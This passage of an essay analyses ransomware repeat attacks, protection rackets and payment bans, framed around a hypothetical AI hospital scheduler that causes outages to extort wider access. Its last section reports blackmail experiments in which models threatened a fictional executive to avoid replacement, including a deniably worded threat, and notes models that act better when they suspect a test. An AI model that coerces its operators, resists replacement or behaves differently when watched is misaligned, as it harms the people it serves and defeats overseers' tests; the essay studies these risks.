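The six-stage study by Meurs and colleagues is unusual because it covers what happened to victims after they paid. Of its 481 victims, 119 paid. Three of the 119 (2.5%) never received a decryption key, and eight (6.7%) received one that came late, opened only some files or did not work at first. At least nine (7.6%) faced a further demand from the same attacker. At least 99 of the 119 had none of these problems on record.

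The reinfection figure has a different denominator, which is all 481 victims, including those who had refused to pay. Seventeen of them (3.5%) suffered another ransomware attack, though one caught the intruders before they could encrypt anything. The paper also gives 3.6%, apparently from adding rounded percentages.

Meurs and colleagues don't report how many of the 17 had paid the first time. Two had not paid and had restored their backups without fully cleaning their systems, and the ransomware returned within days. The paper rules out that all of the other 15 had paid, but even if they had, they would make up less than 13% of payers. No payer in the records suffered a second attack within a year.

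These records miss some attacks. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 40% of Dutch victims go to the police. If the records included 40% of second attacks, the true rate would be about 9% for all victims, and at most about 32% for payers. Some victims were also first attacked shortly before the data ended in January 2023, which left little time for a second attack to be recorded.

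Attackers who came back for more money usually claimed that the first payment covered only part of the damage. One victim paid €24,000 to unlock three servers, then €32,000 for another four, then a final €10,000. Another paid €10,000 and was then told that this covered only one server and that the whole network would cost about €1.3 million. It refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. Nearly all the victims who faced repeat demands had no working backups, so paying once left them no better able to refuse the next demand.

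Victims could sometimes appeal to the attackers' interests. One manufacturer paid €22,000 but received only one of the three keys it needed. It got the other two without paying more by pointing out how much the attackers' reputation would suffer.

None of the nine further demands involved stolen data that the attacker had promised to delete, but victims may not find out about a broken promise for years. One group's promise also doesn't bind anyone else who has a copy, so victims can face a new threat even if that group keeps its word. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. Coveware reports that someone apparently paid to have the data deleted, and that a separate group then turned out to have samples of it and the names of the victims. According to Veeam, Icarus had reportedly been hacked itself.

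### Why surveys report so many repeat attacks

The most widely quoted recent figure comes from CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* (2025), in which 83% of organizations that had paid a ransom reported another attack. Cybereason's *Ransomware* (2024) found that nearly 80% of payers were hit a second time and 63% were asked to pay again. Proofpoint (2026) asked about second demands and got a lower figure, 37%. Other surveys report repeat attacks on victims whether or not they paid. The latest edition of Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* found that 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in 12 months. A survey by the security company Barracuda, described in ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times*, found that 31% of victims were hit more than once.

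| Source | Whom the figure covers | What counts as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meurs and colleagues | 119 payers | Further demand by the same attacker | 7.6% |
| Meurs and colleagues | All 481 victims | Another ransomware attack | 3.5% |
| CrowdStrike | Payers | Another attack by anyone | 83% |
| Cybereason | Payers | Second ransomware attack | Almost 80% |
| Proofpoint | Payers | Second demand | 37% |
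| Semperis | All respondents | More than one attack in 12 months | 69% |
| ITPro, on Barracuda | All victims | More than one successful attack in 12 months | 31% |

CrowdStrike's finding that 83% of organizations that paid were attacked again includes attacks by "the same or different threat actor". Some 78% of all the organizations it surveyed, whether or not they had ever paid, reported a ransomware attack in the past year. If an organization has a 78% chance of an attack in any year, an 83% chance of another one after paying is hardly surprising. CrowdStrike doesn't give the same figure for victims who refused to pay, so the survey can't show whether paying made further attacks more likely.

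Respondents to these surveys also seem to have had very different experiences from most organizations. CrowdStrike surveyed 1,100 senior technology staff in seven countries, all at organizations with at least 250 employees. The UK government's survey found ransomware at only 1% of businesses, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Most British businesses are small, but Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that just 1.3% of large Dutch companies are hit by ransomware each year. Some of CrowdStrike's respondents may have counted failed attempts. In Proofpoint's survey, 93% of affected American organizations said they had paid, which is hard to reconcile with the 19% of Coveware's clients who paid in the second quarter of 2026.

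Sometimes one break-in looks like two attacks. According to Bitdefender's *Claimed twice five reasons same ransomware victim appears under two flags*, an affiliate who never receives a share of the ransom may take the stolen data to another group, which then makes its own demand. This might help explain a strange result in Cybereason's *Ransomware True Cost to Business Study Reveals Organizations Pay Multiple Ransom Demands* (2022), where 68% of the payers who were hit again said the second attack came within a month. That would be over half of all payers, whereas the Dutch records contain no such case within a year.

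Changing the denominator can also make the same survey answers look much worse. Semperis' *2025 ransomware study reveals relentless cyberattacks global organizations* (2025) reports that 38% of companies paid more than once, while the full Semperis report gives 55%. Both figures are probably right, because about 69% of victims paid, and 55% of 69% is 38%. The 55% is therefore a share of the victims who paid, and the 38% is a share of all victims.

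These companies sell protection against ransomware, and frightening figures help them sell it. Vanson Bourne, which ran CrowdStrike's survey, describes the report as supporting CrowdStrike's "commercial momentum and go-to-market efforts". The answers may still be true, but CrowdStrike has little reason to publish a comparison that might make the headline less alarming. The Dutch study's lead author works for the police, who would gain little from showing that criminals keep their promises.

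Barracuda's figures allow a rough comparison between payers and refusers. Overall, 32% of victims paid, rising to 37% of those hit more than once. Since 31% of victims were hit more than once, the share of payers with repeat attacks was

0.37 × 0.31 / 0.32 ≈ 36%

The same calculation gives 29% for victims who did not pay. The seven-point gap may not mean that paying attracts attackers, because an organization attacked twice has two chances to pay. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that paying brings more attacks, and somewhat better evidence that it gives little protection from other criminals, who were not part of the deal.

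How often the same attacker returns is less certain. Thubron's *Almost half of all ransomware victims are hit again* describes a 2021 survey in which about 80% of payers suffered a second attack. Victims blamed the same group for 46% of those attacks, which is equivalent to 37% of all payers. That matches Proofpoint's figure for second demands and is about five times the Dutch figure. The Dutch figure is a minimum, but it comes from case files, while the survey's victims may only have been guessing who attacked them.

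### Easy targets or returning attackers

Criminologists have two main explanations for why the same people are victimized repeatedly. Farrell and Pease (2017), in *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, call them "flag" and "boost". A flag is a lasting feature of a victim, such as a weak back door, that attracts one offender after another. A boost comes from the first crime itself. Burglars learn the layout of a house and what is worth stealing, so they or their friends come back.

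Lasting differences in how vulnerable companies are, known as flags, can by themselves produce a lot of repeat victimization. Suppose that 100 careless companies each have a 50% chance of being attacked every year, 900 careful ones each have a 1% chance, and attackers learn nothing from earlier attacks. In the first year, attackers hit about 59 companies, 50 of them careless. About 25 of those 59 are attacked again in the second year. That is 42% of the first year's victims, compared with 6% of all companies.

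The timing of repeat attacks seems to support the idea that one attack raises the risk of another. Farrell and Pease describe a study of 6,684 computer sites in which 27% suffered at least three attacks. Repeats were most likely in the first week and tended to be of the same type, which suggests that the same offenders may have returned. SC Magazine's *Ransomware victims clobbered by repeat attacks* reports that Akamai analysed ransomware groups' websites and found that victims were almost six times more likely to be attacked again over the next three months. But a company is easiest to break into before it has repaired the original weakness, so new attackers could produce the same pattern. And since those websites mostly list victims who have not paid, any added risk in Akamai's data probably came from the break-in rather than a payment.

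To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same organizations for several years, including some that nobody had attacked. They would need to record how secure each organization was before its first attack, when it repaired its security, and who carried out each attack. If boosts matter, the second attacker should often be the first one again, or someone who bought access from them. In *A networked boost*, Lantz and Ruback (2017) tested explanations of this kind for burglary by mapping which burglars had worked together and which places they had burgled. Researchers could do something similar with ransomware affiliates who move between groups.

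To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would also need to compare victims who paid with those who did not, where both groups had equally good security and had suffered similar break-ins. The best cases would be those in which something unrelated to security, such as a bank holding up the transfer, determined whether the victim paid.

The Dutch records point mostly to flags, meaning lasting weaknesses that make a victim an easy target. Half of the 14 repeat victims paid after the second attack, compared with a quarter of all victims. Most of the seven that paid had never divided up their networks, so the attackers could reach their backups. Of the seven that did not pay the second time, at least two had bought better backups because of the first attack. The numbers are tiny, but some organizations seem to learn from an attack while others remain just as exposed.

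Repairing the weakness should help whichever explanation is right. Farrell and Pease cite a review of projects to protect repeat victims, mostly of burglary. On average, the projects prevented over a fifth of crimes. Yet only 38% of the organizations in CrowdStrike's survey had fixed the problem that let the attackers in.

Boosts would probably matter more for the hospital's scheduling software than for burglary, because the software is always there and could learn from every concession, while a burglar has to remember the house and return to it. The hospital would be more like the victims who paid to recover their servers a few at a time than the companies that suffered a new break-in two years later.

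### Rackets built on regular payments

Protection rackets don't end with a payment. The collector comes back every week or month, and the victim expects it.

For years, gangs in El Salvador charged businesses for operating in their territory. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2020) examines about 50,000 extortion payments by a large wholesale distributor. In 2016 the gangs agreed not to attack one another. Violence fell sharply, but payments rose by 15% to 20% in areas where gangs had previously competed. Much of the increase reached shops and their customers through higher prices, including for medicines.

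Firms probably kept paying because the gangs controlled the streets and were hard to avoid while doing business. Each payment was also small compared with the cost of giving up a route, and firms could pass on part of the bill. The truce also shows that extortion can increase while visible harm decreases. If the hospital's outages stopped, the AI system might have lost its leverage, or the managers might be giving it everything it wanted.

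The Salvadoran government used overwhelming force to break the gangs' extortion racket. After a wave of killings in March 2022, it declared a state of emergency and imprisoned tens of thousands of people. The news outlet El Faro reported in early 2023 that the gangs had largely lost control of their old neighbourhoods and that residents had stopped paying. The crackdown also did great harm, and human rights organizations have documented arbitrary arrests and deaths in custody.

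Sicilians weakened the Mafia's protection racket more gradually. The pizzo, the Mafia's regular charge on businesses, lasted partly because anyone who refused to pay was likely to be alone in refusing. Libero Grassi, a clothing manufacturer in Palermo, refused publicly in January 1991, got little support from other business owners, and was murdered that August. In 2004 a group of young people put up stickers across the city saying that a people who pay the pizzo have no dignity. Their movement, Addiopizzo, began publishing a list of businesses that refused to pay and asked shoppers to support them.

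Numbers protect people who refuse if the racketeers can punish only a few of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop pays €6,000 a year, that punishment would cost it €100,000, and that the Mafia can punish five shops a year before the police catch up. A lone refuser can expect punishment. If *n* shops refuse, each has a 5/*n* chance of it, and refusing is cheaper when

(5/*n*) × €100,000 < €6,000

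At least 84 shops would have to refuse together. Customers who prefer those shops would lower that number, and so would faster arrests.

Addiopizzo's own effect is hard to measure, because police arrested several leading Mafia bosses in the same years, and businesses that the Mafia rarely troubled may have been the most willing to join. The pizzo has also survived in parts of Palermo. Still, the public list let business owners refuse to pay as a group, rather than alone as Grassi had.

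Being numerous would protect hospitals from an AI scheduler less than it protects a gang's victims. A gang has only so many people to send, but copies of the scheduler could cause outages in 84 hospitals as easily as in one. The hospitals could still share the cost of an investigation.

### Ransom and tribute

Paying an AI system that can keep causing outages is more like paying tribute than paying a ransom. People pay a ransom once to end a single attack, but they pay tribute regularly to be left alone.

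Ransomware groups and protection rackets have different reasons to keep their word. A ransomware group that cheats one victim risks losing payments from later victims who hear about it. A racketeer who takes too much loses future payments from the same victim, as does the AI in Thompson's model. Suppose a gang collects $100 a month from a shop and could instead take $3,000 worth of goods at once, which would close it. If the gang has a 1% chance each month of losing the territory, it can expect about $10,000 from continuing to collect, so it should leave the shop open. If the chance is 10%, it can expect only about $1,000 and should take the goods. An AI system that expected to be replaced within months would have the same reason to take what it could at once.

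The victim can also check more easily whether tribute works. The shopkeeper knows after a month whether the windows are intact and can stop paying if they aren't, which makes conceding more attractive.

At the earlier figures, however, three years of conceding would cost the hospital as much as replacing the scheduler. Managers therefore keep conceding longest when they expect to leave before a replacement would pay for itself.

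An AI system can keep its access more easily than a racketeer can keep collecting the pizzo. The racketeer has to send someone to collect, which gives the police a chance to make an arrest and the shopkeeper a chance to refuse. Once the hospital has lifted its restrictions, the scheduler keeps its access until somebody takes it away. The hospital could remove this advantage by making the wider access expire every month unless a manager approves it again by name.

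## Whether bans on paying work

The Palermo shopkeepers who joined Addiopizzo chose together not to pay, whereas a payment ban would force organizations to refuse. Laszka and colleagues asked in 2017 whether the law should penalize payers, but didn't work out what a penalty would do. Two American states have since banned public bodies from paying, and Britain has announced that it will too, but nobody has yet shown that such a law reduces attacks.

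### How a ban should work

A criminal who only wants money will attack when

*q* × *R* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the victim pays, *R* is the average payment and *c* is the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 and one victim in five pays $100,000. The average attack then brings in $20,000. If a ban cut the share of victims who pay to 2%, the average would fall to $2,000 and the attacks would lose money. The ban doesn't have to stop every payment. It only has to push *q* below 5%.

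The harms of a ban also start immediately, while any benefits come later, because attackers first have to notice that victims have stopped paying. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025), which sets out the British interior ministry's reasoning for a ban, expects attacks to continue until criminals learn this. Meanwhile, some victims who would have paid face a slower and more expensive recovery.

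A ban should also help victims in negotiations. Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up the power to concede. When a manager says "we can't pay," it normally sounds like haggling, but it is easier to believe if paying is a crime.

For that to work, the penalty has to make paying worse than refusing. If *L* is what the victim loses by refusing, *F* is the fine and *π* is the chance of getting caught, a victim that cares only about cost will still pay when

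*R* + *πF* < *L*

Fines for paying a ransom mostly stop victims who could have managed without paying, while the most desperate victims still pay. For example, if the ransom is $400,000, refusing would cost $2 million, and paying carries a 50% chance of a $500,000 fine, the victim pays because paying costs only $650,000 on average. Prison for the manager who approved the payment might work better, since that manager doesn't personally bear the cost of refusing.

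A victim that pays illegally also gives the attackers something new to threaten it with. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022), Allan Liska, a ransomware expert at the security company Recorded Future, described how a school could pay through a response firm and record the money as a monthly fee. The attackers, who would have kept the chat logs, could later threaten to tell everyone. In the example above, silence would be worth up to $500,000 to the victim. The Home Office expects most reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse to handle illegal payments, which would make secret payments harder but probably not impossible.

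### Attackers who don't know whom the ban covers

Ransomware groups often attack whichever organisations they can break into. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that some participants at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a London defence think tank, doubted for this reason that a British ban would reduce attacks much. They also thought British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world's total, so the criminals would lose little income.

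Suppose a ban covers one in ten of the victims in the earlier example, and the attackers can't tell which ones. Their average income per attack falls from $20,000 to $18,200, so they keep attacking. The organizations under the ban suffer as many attacks as before and have one less way to recover.

The Home Office's assessment also describes attackers as opportunistic, but concludes from this that the risk of a ban pushing attacks onto other businesses is low. Yet if attackers don't choose victims by sector, they will keep attacking hospitals too, and if they do choose by sector, some of the attacks that hospitals avoid will probably hit someone else. The assessment argues more convincingly that Britain would still benefit if attacks moved away from power stations or out of the country.

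Attackers might keep hitting organizations under a ban to discourage other states from passing one. Brett Callow, then an analyst at the antivirus company Emsisoft, told The Record that more states would pass bans if ransomware groups left such organizations alone, so the groups have an interest in attacking them. This would make sense for a single large group. But with dozens of competing groups, each would carry out unpaid attacks at its own expense and share the benefit with its rivals, so most would probably leave the attacks to others. Copies of one AI system that shared an aim would not have this problem.

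### North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina passed the first state ban on ransomware payments in November 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states' ransomware payment bans curb threat* describes how the two bans differ in scope.

| | North Carolina | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | State agencies, courts, legislature, cities, counties, public schools and colleges | State agencies, counties and municipalities |
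| Schools | Included | Exempt |
| What it forbids | Paying or communicating with attackers | Paying "or otherwise" complying with a ransom demand |
| Reporting | Immediately | Within 12 hours |

North Carolina's ban on contacting attackers may matter as much as its ban on paying them. Few of the Dutch victims paid without negotiating, and an official can more easily hide a payment than a week of talks. But a victim barred from talking can't stall for time, or shame the attackers into sending missing keys, as one Dutch manufacturer did.

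Florida had a clear reason to act, because in June 2019 the cities of Riviera Beach and Lake City had each paid about half a million dollars. Callow thinks those payments showed attackers that the public sector could be lucrative. If so, attackers do learn from what victims pay, as the theory requires. Benjamin Wanger, a lawyer who has written about the Florida law, defended its exemption for schools because they provide essential services and hold a lot of data about children. Those are also reasons to extort schools, and a Texas school district had paid nearly $550,000 the summer before.

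The only figures on results are from North Carolina, and they are very limited. GovTech's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies in the first half of 2022 and that none of them paid. Attacks on public bodies were up on 2021 but below the 2020 peak of 17, though at the same rate the full year would have had 20, a new record. The state's chief information officer said it was too early to tell whether the ban would deter anyone.

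The absence of payments is also weak evidence that the bans work, because state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, according to Liska's data. If each had a 10% chance of paying without a ban, there was a 35% chance that none of the ten would pay.

Even several more years of such figures might not show whether bans deter attacks. If a state averages 15 attacks a year, chance alone will produce anything from about 8 to 23 in most years. A ban that prevented a third of the attacks would bring the average down to 10, which is still within that range. Researchers would need to combine data from many states with bans, compare them with similar states without bans, and allow for the general rise in attacks. No such study seems to exist, so the state laws provide no good evidence either way.

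Critics also complain that the laws forbid payment without offering victims an alternative. Liska called them "all stick and no carrot", since most small towns have no full-time security staff. North Carolina's law came with no extra money for security, though the state could receive about $26.4 million in federal funds over four years. The state did offer victims a task force, including the National Guard, to help them recover. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, said the law lets the task force work faster because nobody has to decide whether to pay.

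### The British plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a similar ban for the whole public sector and operators of critical national infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) gives hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs as examples. According to BBC reporting cited by Zorz, the ban will also apply when criminals have only stolen data, and organizations that break it will face penalties, including fines.

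None of this is law yet. The government intends to legislate through a National Security Bill and to give more detail in its National Cyber Action Plan. CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* reported on 4 December that the plan was due the following week and that none of the requirements was in force.

Medium and large organizations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. Smaller businesses could report voluntarily. Organizations outside the ban could still pay but would have to tell the government within 24 hours of paying. The government has also promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized firms defend themselves and recover.

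This is weaker than what the government first proposed. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) describes the earlier scheme, under which any victim outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying. Officials could then have blocked payments to sanctioned criminals or payments that broke terrorism finance law. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) points out that the December announcement doesn't mention the scheme and leaves officials no chance to intervene before a victim pays.

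In the government's consultation, 47% of respondents favoured the broadest version of the scheme and 44% opposed it. Organizations liked it much less than individuals did, and worried about how long officials would take to decide while their systems were down. Wired-Gov's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026) argued that Britain should instead build up a body of accredited responders who could move as fast as the criminals.

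The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but won't publish a full list, for security reasons. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no answer. Anyone who reads English well knows that a hospital or a council is covered. An electricity supplier or data centre would have to tell its attackers that it was on a list they can't see, and the attackers would have little reason to believe it because any company could say the same.

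The ban would also cover only a small share of British organizations. The Home Office counted about 12,500 public bodies. It had no strict definition of critical infrastructure, so it assumed that this makes up 1% of private organizations, or about 26,700. The two groups together are roughly 1.5% of all organizations. The ban doesn't include suppliers, although an attack on a hospital's supplier can do as much damage as one on the hospital itself. After criminals attacked Synnovis, a pathology company part-owned by the NHS, in 2024, two London hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Most respondents wanted suppliers included, and the government said in 2025 that it was still considering how to do so.

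The ban may not change much for public bodies, because they already can't use central government money to pay ransoms, and criminals attacked them anyway. An attack on Redcar and Cleveland council in 2020 left about 135,000 people without access to online services and, by the council's estimate, cost it £8.7 million. Supporters can reply that attackers may not have known about a spending rule, and that they would be more likely to hear about a much-publicized law.

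The government doesn't know how much good the ban would do. The Home Office assessment puts the ban's cost at £2.1 million over ten years but gives no figure for its benefits, or for what victims would spend on recovering without paying. These missing amounts are likely to be by far the largest, so the total doesn't show whether the ban is worthwhile. The assessment does cite 2023 industry research in which victims who paid lost $5.06 million on average, excluding the ransom, and those who refused lost $5.17 million. This small difference may understate the cost of refusing, because the victims who paid were probably in worse trouble to begin with and might have lost far more if they had refused.

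In the consultation, 72% of respondents backed the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organizations it covered. Support was higher, at 82%, among respondents from infrastructure and the public sector, who would be subject to it. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and their expectation that the ban would deter attacks doesn't show that it would.

Measuring the effect of a ban will be difficult. A minister told Parliament that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how many victims pay, because too few report attacks (Narayan, 2026, *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity*). Compulsory reporting should help, but if it begins on the same day as the ban, recorded attacks may jump because more victims have to report them. Starting compulsory reporting a year earlier would give the government a baseline.

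### Whether governments would make exceptions

A ban is a much weaker deterrent if attackers expect the government to pay anyway. Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consultancy in North Carolina, told GovTech that the state's law would be "broken quickly" if an attack stopped an emergency call centre from answering calls. Main insisted that the law has no exceptions. A Pennsylvania bill would have allowed payments after the governor declared a disaster.

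British ministers have also hesitated over whether to allow exemptions from a ransomware payment ban. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* (2025), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering national security exemptions because it didn't want people to face a choice "between a hospital shutting down or going to jail". Two weeks later, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Cybercrime*, said there was no final decision. Respondents to the consultation had favoured exceptions by 43% to 40%. The December 2026 announcement describes an outright ban for infrastructure and mentions no exemptions, but the details could still include some.

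An exemption for emergencies gives attackers a reason to cause emergencies. Suppose an attack that shuts down a hospital costs $50,000 and could bring in $5 million. It is worth trying if the attackers see more than a 1% chance that a minister will allow payment. Few governments could convince attackers that the chance was that low when patients' lives were at stake.

A ban on paying is most believable against low-grade disruption, because victims can bear the harm. A minister can refuse an exemption for half a day of cancelled hospital appointments without much difficulty. An AI system that kept each outage small to avoid provoking anyone would also keep it too small to make the government relent, so it would have to rely on the hospital secretly paying despite the ban.

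### Laws against paying kidnappers

Governments tried to stop ransom payments long before ransomware existed. Criminal gangs in Italy kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom from the late 1960s onwards, with a peak of about 75 in 1977. A 1991 law required magistrates to freeze the assets of the victim's close family, which some magistrates were already doing. The law worked mainly by blocking the family's access to its money, so it didn't depend on frightened relatives obeying a ban.

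Kidnappings in Italy fell well below their peak during the 1980s, when the police were arresting many of the kidnappers, and became rare in the 1990s. Supporters of payment bans often credit the law that froze families' assets. Families could get around the freeze by borrowing from friends or not telling the police, so some of the later decline may reflect unreported kidnappings. Magistrates could also authorize a payment as part of an investigation, and kidnappers released the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini in 1998 after receiving a ransom. The freeze may well have helped, but the national totals don't show how much of the decline was due to it rather than to the arrests.

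Colombia's experience looks much worse for bans, though it was hardly a fair test. Law 40 of 1993 punished people who helped to pay ransoms and let the authorities freeze families' assets. Kidnappings then rose from about 1,000 a year to more than 3,500 in 2000. But the full ban lasted less than a year. In November 1993, the Constitutional Court struck down the penalties for families who paid to save a relative, on the ground that the state can't punish people for an act of necessity. Guerrilla groups that relied on ransoms were also growing, and kidnappings fell sharply only after the government's military campaign against those groups in the 2000s.

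The ruling shows that judges as well as ministers can make exceptions. A court might be less forgiving to a hospital trust than to a mother, but if patients were dying, the trust's lawyers would make much the same argument.

### Refusing concessions to terrorists

Better statistics exist on hostage-taking by terrorists. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. Using a statistical model that allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift over time, it estimated that kidnappers' past successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26% to 57%.

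That strongly supports the idea that concessions invite more attacks, but doesn't prove it. Kidnappers tend to win concessions where they are well organized and the state is weak, and kidnapping would probably grow in such places even without concessions.

Brian Jenkins of RAND was more sceptical in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). The United States adopted its no-concessions policy in 1973, when President Nixon refused the demands of gunmen holding diplomats in Khartoum and the gunmen then killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins found little evidence that the policy had since protected Americans. Kidnappers' choices seemed to depend more on local conditions and on who was within reach.

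Kidnappers may also want things that a government can't withhold, such as publicity. In the 1970s, Jenkins and two RAND colleagues studied 77 international hostage incidents. When the hostage-takers demanded more than safe passage, they got at least part of it about 40% of the time, but they were almost certain to get publicity.

Refusing to pay ransoms can have terrible consequences for hostages. A 2017 study by the think tank New America, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries, some of whose governments are widely believed to pay, but only 25% of their American hostages. The difference may not be entirely due to ransoms, because some groups may have treated Americans worse regardless of their government's policy.

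Jenkins and the economists could both be right, because they were asking different questions. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner is nearest, each ransom encourages more kidnapping of people from every country, and one country's refusal to pay does little to protect its own citizens. Opportunistic ransomware groups probably behave similarly. This favours broad bans, ideally covering many countries, over narrow ones. Jarvis has said that Britain was discussing the idea with allies, some of which were interested in similar bans.

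### What a ban could do about an AI system

An AI system might respond to a ban more readily than criminals do. A scheduler that plans ahead would know which hospital it worked in, and it could read the law and see whether the managers obeyed it. The scheduler would also depend on that hospital for concessions. But it might adapt by seeking something the law didn't mention, such as computing power, or by leaving the disruption to copies of itself in private clinics that the ban didn't cover.

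A ban can't deter a system that doesn't weigh rewards. If training has given the scheduler a habit of failing under restrictions, it will fail whatever the law forbids. A ban could still weaken the habit in later versions, because outages that never led to wider access would no longer improve results in training. Exceptions would be especially harmful here. Psychologists have found that animals rewarded only now and then often keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. If the outages are ordinary faults, a ban can only hinder repairs.

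Defining the forbidden concession would be even harder. An organization would never otherwise transfer a ransom, but IT departments loosen restrictions every day for good reasons. The phrase "or otherwise comply" in Florida's ban could cover giving an AI system more access, but it applies only to a victim responding to a ransom demand, and nobody in the hospital example has made one. North Carolina's ban on communicating with attackers would also be hard to apply, because staff have to use the scheduler to run the operating theatres.

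The law could instead set a time limit that applies regardless of motive. For example, staff might have seven days to restore any restriction lifted after an outage, unless someone outside the department agrees to leave it off. This would cover the hospital's lapse after its fifth outage, whereas a law that only forbade staff to grant access as a concession would not, because nobody decided to concede.

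Such a rule would mostly apply to repairs of ordinary faults. Suppose 19 outages in 20 are ordinary faults and each review costs $5,000 in staff time and delay. The hospital would spend $100,000 on reviews for every deliberate outage. If each outage costs $50,000, the rule would be worthwhile only if stopping that one deliberate outage from succeeding prevented more than two later ones. The reviewer would also have to recognize the deliberate outage, which might look just like the other 19.

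Britain's decision to require reports only after payment would do less damage if victims gave an AI system more access instead of money. Officials who learn of a ransom payment a day later can seldom recover the money, but they can order a hospital to restore a restriction it lifted. Even so, a day might be long enough for the system to copy passwords or open another way in.

The Italian law suggests making concessions difficult as well as illegal. A hospital could require two keys to loosen the scheduler's restrictions, one held by its own IT department and the other by a regulator or another hospital. An exhausted engineer could then not give in alone at night. The drawback is that the engineer would also have to wake someone else to fix a genuine fault.

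## What AI systems have done so far

The hospital's scheduler is invented, but researchers have put real AI systems in situations that give them a reason to threaten someone, and AI agents have harmed real people and companies. To gain leverage through disruption, an AI system would have to cause harm, make a demand, promise to stop, keep up the harm while people refuse, and get a concession. The first four steps roughly match the conditions for coercion that Schelling and Gomez described. No case publicly reported up to December 2026 seems to include all five steps.

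### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether 16 AI models from several developers would blackmail a fictional executive called Kyle. Each model played Alex, an agent that read a company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that Kyle was about to have Alex replaced and was having an affair, but nobody told the models to use the affair against him.

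Most of the models blackmailed Kyle. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and GPT-4o in only 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers added a little to its instructions, after which it did so in 12% of runs. In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

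These rates come from a version in which the models faced replacement and the company was abandoning a goal that the researchers had told the models to pursue, serving American interests. Either pressure alone was enough to make some models do harm, and no model did harm when both were absent.

The researchers deliberately closed off the models' other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic did this to produce one kind of misbehaviour that was easy to count, and noted that models preferred ethical methods when they had any. The rates therefore show what those models did when they appeared to have no alternative, and are very weak evidence of how often they would threaten an ordinary employer.

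Blackmail of this sort is also badly suited to low-grade disruption because an agent can reveal a secret only once, whereas a scheduler can fail every few weeks. Anthropic counted the threats but did not test whether a real executive would have given in.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 came closer to applying pressure without an open threat. It reasoned that blackmail might backfire and would leave evidence. It then wrote to Kyle that he had personal considerations deserving careful thought, and noted in its reasoning that this wording kept the threat deniable.

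### What newer models do in such tests

Newer models seem to do much better on the original scenarios. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in those scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason more carefully about ethics, reran the blackmail scenario and another in which a model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit before a decision but appeared to be heading towards refusal.

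Models may simply have learned to recognize these scenarios, which are now famous. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones. Anthropic had already stopped trusting its own versions by the time it released Claude Haiku 4.5. The company decided not to report the full results because the model so often said it might be in a test, according to the safety report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

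凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of the latest evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Suspicion matters because it can change what a model does. When Claude Opus 4 said that it was probably in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of runs. When it said that the situation was real, it did so in 55.1%. Suppose a new model behaved exactly like Opus 4 in each case, but took 96% of its runs to be tests. Its blackmail rate would be

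0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55.1% ≈ 8%

Testers would see a low rate of blackmail, even though the model would blackmail someone in more than half of the situations it believed were real. This illustration is pessimistic, because a model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is. Anthropic has also trained its newer models to behave better, so some of the improvement is probably real.

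Anthropic tries to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

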